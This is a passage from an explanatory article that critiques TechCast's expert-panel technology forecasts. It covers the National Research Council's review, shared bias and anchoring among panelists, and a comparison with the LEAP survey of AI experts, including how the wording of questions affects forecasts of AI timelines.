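| Complex manual work | 19% | 18% | 5 points |
| Routine work | 35% | 17% | 8 points |
| Service and knowledge work | 34% | 31% | 9 points |
| Creative work | 4% | 15% | 12 points |
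| Guaranteed minimum income | 0% | 8% | 11 points |
| Unemployment | 8% | 11% | 6 points |

Halal and colleagues call this result "Muddling Through". They describe the three-point rise in unemployment as modest and expect new creative jobs to make up for the lost routine ones. But in their own figures, the three shrinking kinds of work lose 22 points between them, and creative work gains only 11. The other 11 points go to unemployment and to the guaranteed minimum income, which the study treats as an alternative to unemployment benefits, so the share of the labour force without a job rises from 8 to 19 percent.

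The experts disagreed most about creative work and the minimum income. For creative work, the standard deviation was 12 points around a mean of 15, which suggests that some experts expected hardly any growth and others expected at least a quarter of the labour force to do it. Halal and colleagues wrote two alternative scenarios based on this disagreement.

Halal gives a 20 to 30 percent chance to his "Higher-Order Growth" scenario, in which creative work gains 20 to 30 points and there is full employment. In the "Unemployment Crisis" scenario, Davies and Kolber argue that AI will take over complex skills faster than people can retrain, and that few people have the creative or entrepreneurial ability to build a career on it. They see a "strong possibility" of this but give no probability. In their essay in the survey's background analysis, they predicted that employment would fall by at least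 20 percent. In "Muddling Through", the panel's averages imply a fall of about 12 percent (from 92 to 81 percent of the labour force), which is more than half of that minimum.

The panel also chose from a list of policies for reducing unemployment. Better education and training came first with 56 percent, followed by help for entrepreneurs and innovators with 45 percent. Only 18 percent chose lower taxes and less regulation.

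The unemployment forecast will be fairly easy to check in 2030. For it to be right, unemployment would have to double from its mid-2020s level. The minimum-income forecast will be harder to check. The study includes means-tested schemes and puts their current share at zero, but France has had a means-tested minimum income since 1988. Whoever scores the forecast will have to decide whether such schemes count, and if they do, the panel's starting figure was wrong.

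## What do critics object to, and how good are the replies?

### The National Research Council's review

The most detailed outside criticism of TechCast is in the National Research Council committee's 2010 study. The committee wanted to design a system that would warn the US government about disruptive technologies, and it compared its ideal with three existing systems: TechCast, Delta Scan and X2. For Delta Scan, the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre collected the views of more than 250 experts on the next 50 years of science and technology. X2, a project of the Institute for the Future, combined expert workshops, an online platform, and games in which members of the public played out possible futures.

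The committee liked TechCast's simplicity. A small staff could run it, the experts never had to meet, and each new answer updated the forecast at once. The committee attributed the good participation to the steady supply of new questions. It also valued TechCast's numerical forecasts and suggested that X2's operators start asking for dates too.

Its objections to TechCast were:

- The staff choose the topics, and don't disclose how they screen and analyze them.
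- The make-up of the panel strongly affects the results, but the criteria for joining are unclear.
- There is no apparent process for reducing bias.
- The site is only in English and has no regional analysis.
- TechCast doesn't publish signposts, meaning events or figures that would show whether a forecast is on track.
- The result is "a single view of the future".

The lack of disclosure is probably the most serious objection, because outsiders can't check whether the choice of topics or experts favors early dates. Six years later, Halal's slides described the panel as a "Diverse Sample" of "Thought Leaders", but gave no criteria for choosing its members.

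TechCast could easily add the missing signposts. For example, its forecast that half the world would be online by 2019 started from about 43 percent in 2015. Linear growth would have brought the share to 46.5 percent in 2017, so a client could have checked the forecast against that figure halfway through.

The objection to a single view of the future depends more on what the client wants. The committee's sponsors worried about surprises, so the committee wanted several alternative futures, including unlikely ones. A company deciding when to build a factory may well prefer one date. But a single date can hide disagreement among the experts. If half expect a technology in 2020 and half in 2040, their average is 2030, a year none of them chose. Halal's 2016 jobs study partly met this objection by adding two alternative scenarios to the panel's averages.

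The effect of language is harder to judge. All three systems were English-only, and the National Research Council committee could find no process for reducing bias in any of them. In its general chapter on bias, the committee cites a 1977 study in which bilingual managers gave more extreme answers in English than in their native language. Nobody seems to have tested whether answering in English affects the dates that TechCast's experts choose.

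The committee rated the systems on six characteristics:

| Characteristic | TechCast | X2 | Delta Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Partially meets | Partially meets | Partially meets |
| Forecast methods | Partially meets | Partially meets | Partially meets |
| Forecast team | Partially meets | Partially meets | Partially meets |
| Data output | Partially meets | Partially meets | Largely meets |
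| Processing tools | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| System attributes | Partially meets | Partially meets | Limited |
| Overall | Partially meets | Partially meets | Partially meets |

TechCast has presented this review as an award. According to the Policy Studies Organization's 2012 conference notice, the National Academies cited TechCast as "one of the top three systems available". Halal went further in his myForesight article, calling it "one of the three best systems in the world". By 2021, the directory entry on LiveForever.club described TechCast as "one of the best", without the number.

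The committee reviewed three forecasting systems, chosen partly for convenience, and did not rank the world's systems. It looked for systems that covered several fields of technology, consulted several experts, and would give it access and a meeting with a senior member of staff. It included X2 because the study's sponsor asked for it, and chose TechCast and Delta Scan so that it could compare different approaches. TechCast's ratings were identical to X2's. The committee did say that any of the three could serve as the foundation for a better system, a compliment that TechCast could have quoted accurately.

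### Do experts' biases wash out?

Halal's main answer to worries about bias is in the KMWorld column, which probably predates the committee's study. He accepts that experts have biases but argues that these are "usually distributed normally, washing out in the aggregate results".

Averaging does remove one kind of error. Suppose each expert's answer is the true year, plus an error that the whole panel shares, plus an error of the expert's own:

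answer = true year + shared bias + individual error

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, they tend to cancel. With TechCast's average standard deviation of 4.3 years, these errors would typically shift the panel's mean by 1.1 years for 15 experts (4.3/√15) and 0.4 years for 100 (4.3/√100).

A shared bias is in every answer, so it is also in the average. If the whole panel leans five years too early, the mean will be about five years too early whether there are 15 experts, 100 or 10,000. Combining the two kinds of error gives a typical total of 5.1 years for 15 experts (√(5² + 1.1²)) and 5.0 years for 100, so the extra 85 experts barely help.

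Halal's remark about the normal distribution doesn't show that the experts' biases cancel out, because a normal distribution can be centered on any value. The experts' errors could be normally distributed around an average of five years too early. The biases would cancel out only if they averaged zero, and Halal gives no evidence that they do. Halal also concedes in the same column that the experts' consensus "can be in error".

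Some general evidence supports Halal. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so forecasters as a whole may have no consistent bias. But this finding is about many forecasts taken together. If a panel were five years too early about fuel cells and five years too late about gene therapy, its average bias would be zero, and a company investing in fuel cells would still have the wrong date. The argument therefore works better for Halal's macro-forecasts, which combine dozens of technologies, although even there a general optimism about technology wouldn't cancel out.

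### Where a shared bias could come from

Nobody appears to have measured the shared bias of TechCast's panel. The committee objected that it could see no safeguards, and general research on expert judgment suggests two ways such a bias could arise.

One concern is how experts join the panel. Many of TechCast's experts nominate themselves, and all are volunteers. Someone excited by new technology has more reason to volunteer than someone who thinks most of it is hype. TechCast also asks its experts to concentrate on the fields they know best, so the people who answer a question about hypersonic planes may be those who believe in them most. In its chapter on bias, the National Research Council committee warns that communities often form around similar views and may then be less willing to consider others. It also says that asking only older, established experts about the future is a common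 mistake. The chapter doesn't mention TechCast, but a panel of chief executives and "thought leaders" is at some risk of this.

A panel's forecast can depend heavily on who is on it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this 11 years earlier than the others. If their share of a panel rose from 20 to 50 percent, the panel's average date would move about three years earlier without anyone changing their mind.

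The other likely source is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. TechCast's background analyses routinely include other people's forecasts, such as the 2040 date for human-level AI on Halal's slide.

Suppose a panel would have expected a technology in 2032 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1 years, but its briefing quotes a published forecast of 2025. If this anchor pulls each expert's estimate 30 percent of the way towards 2025, the average falls to about 2030. The standard deviation also shrinks by 30 percent, to 4.3 years, which makes the experts look more certain.

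TechCast needs the background analysis, because experts who know nothing about current adoption would make worse forecasts, and giving everyone the same facts is one of the method's better features. But TechCast could show the adoption data first and withhold other people's forecasts until each expert has entered a date. It could also leave those forecasts out of the briefing for half the panel and compare the two groups' answers.

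### The "Global Crisis Break" study

Halal's *From Doom & Gloom to Optimism & Hope*, which TechCast published in late 2022 or early 2023, has most of these problems. It forecast a "Global Crisis Break", the point at which most people in the world would become optimistic about the future. The experts put it at about 2027, with a probability of 66 percent.

Only 15 people answered. Halal admits that this is fewer than TechCast would like, but says it has learned that "anything over 12" gives a good approximation for its purposes. He is roughly right about random error, because if the answers had TechCast's usual spread, going from 15 experts to 100 would cut the typical random error by only about eight months. But the spread on such a broad question was probably wider than usual, and in a panel of 15, one person changing their answer by 15 years moves the average by a year. More importantly,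 having more than 12 experts doesn't correct a bias they share.

The experts could easily have shared a bias. The study's first round "eyeballed" the trends and arrived at about 2025, which may have anchored later estimates. The post then sets out a scenario in which nearly every trend ends well. Its driving forces include "Peak Trump" and a decline in autocracies, but Donald Trump won the presidency again in 2024. If the experts read this scenario before answering, as TechCast's panel normally does with its briefings, they all started from the same mistaken premise. Halal also quotes support from Owen Davies, whom the 2016 jobs study lists as a TechCast editor, but the post doesn't mention that connection.

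The error band is also inconsistent, at three years in the heading of the results and five in the text below, and Halal doesn't explain the difference. The wider band would run from 2022 to 2032, so its first year was already over or nearly over when the post appeared. Some experts answered "Much Later/Never", but Halal doesn't say how the average accounts for these answers.

Halal printed the doubters' views with their names. One of them, Peter King, expected the first phase of a planetary breakdown by 2050. But Halal then suggested that such people suffer from a "failure of nerve", a phrase he takes from the writer Arthur C. Clarke. This is a poor way to treat dissent in a forecasting study, because King's prediction could be true whether or not he is brave. If panel members expect their doubts to be called cowardice, some will keep quiet or leave, and the next panel will be more optimistic.

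Halal describes the study as both "objective and even handed" and a source of inspiration, and argues that pessimism can be self-fulfilling because it discourages action. He may well be right, but that belief gives TechCast a reason to publish a hopeful date whether or not it is accurate. Pollsters regularly ask people whether they are optimistic, so his forecast could have been testable, but the post doesn't name a poll that would settle it.

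This was an informal study of public mood, so it would be unfair to judge TechCast's forecasts of electric cars or e-commerce by it. But it does show how little the method does to keep the staff's own hopes from affecting a result.

### A comparison with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The design of a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), addresses several of these objections. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, has surveyed experts about AI every month since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the institute sought out the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. LEAP's first report covers 339 experts and has an appendix on how the institute chose them.

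In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part, about four in five of the panel. About one in three of TechCast's experts answered its jobs survey, which left more room for the keenest members to dominate.

LEAP also puts the same questions to two comparison groups, a sample of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of highly accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and where they differ the experts tend to expect somewhat more progress. If the experts were mainly enthusiasts, they should expect much more progress than the superforecasters do. Among the experts, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists don't differ systematically. This is mildly reassuring for Halal, because it suggests that the choice of experts can matter less than critics fear. TechCast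 has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether that holds for its own panel.

LEAP also differs in asking each expert for a range. Along with a middle estimate, experts give one figure they think has a 25 percent chance of being too high and another they think has a 25 percent chance of being too low. This separates disagreement among the experts from each expert's own uncertainty, and each accounts for about half of the total variation. TechCast's standard deviation covers only the disagreement. If the same split applied to its panel, a standard deviation of 4.3 years would mean a total uncertainty of about six years (4.3/√0.51).

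LEAP's questions mostly have numerical answers that people can look up later, such as the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030. The experts also forecast what AI will score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median forecast was 75 percent, and 23 percent of the experts expected a score of 90 percent or more. Anyone can compare such forecasts with the published scores, which would reveal a bias shared by most of the panel.

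LEAP has two disadvantages compared with TechCast. It is expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* page lists a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, whereas TechCast runs on volunteers and a small staff. LEAP is also new. The institute didn't repeat a question from its first survey until 2026, while TechCast's predecessor had completed four rounds by 1998. Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or later, so its better design hasn't yet produced a long record of accuracy.

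### How the wording changes the answer

Even LEAP's questions can go wrong. Its first report said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal, following up an objection by Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030.

The difference can be large. In one of titotal's examples, an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The expert also thinks the panel will choose "rapid" 90 percent of the time if progress is rapid, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent. The actual question was about the share of panelists, which is different from both of these probabilities. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

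The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to ask the question, but titotal's suggestion to also ask experts for their own opinions seems better. The error affected one question out of 18, and critics could find it because the institute had published the full wording. They can't check TechCast's questions in the same way without its survey forms.

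A more general problem is that answers to any survey about dates can depend on how the question is asked. A survey can fix a probability and ask for a year ("By what year is there a 50 percent chance?"), or fix a year and ask for a probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone with consistent beliefs should give matching answers. Grace and colleagues put each version to half of their respondents. Those asked for a year put the 50 percent point for machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while the other half gave probabilities that put it 34 years away.

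The same thing happened on every question about timing in an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). TechCast asks its experts for a year, so its dates may be earlier than if it asked for probabilities. This is an inference from surveys of AI researchers, and nobody has published a test of it on TechCast's panel. TechCast's "most likely year" is also not quite the same as a year with a 50 percent chance.

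Neither survey could show which version is more accurate, so it isn't clear which one TechCast should use. Grace and colleagues used both and gave them equal weight. TechCast could do the same by randomly assigning half of its experts to each version, which would also show how much its forecasts depend on the way it asks the question.
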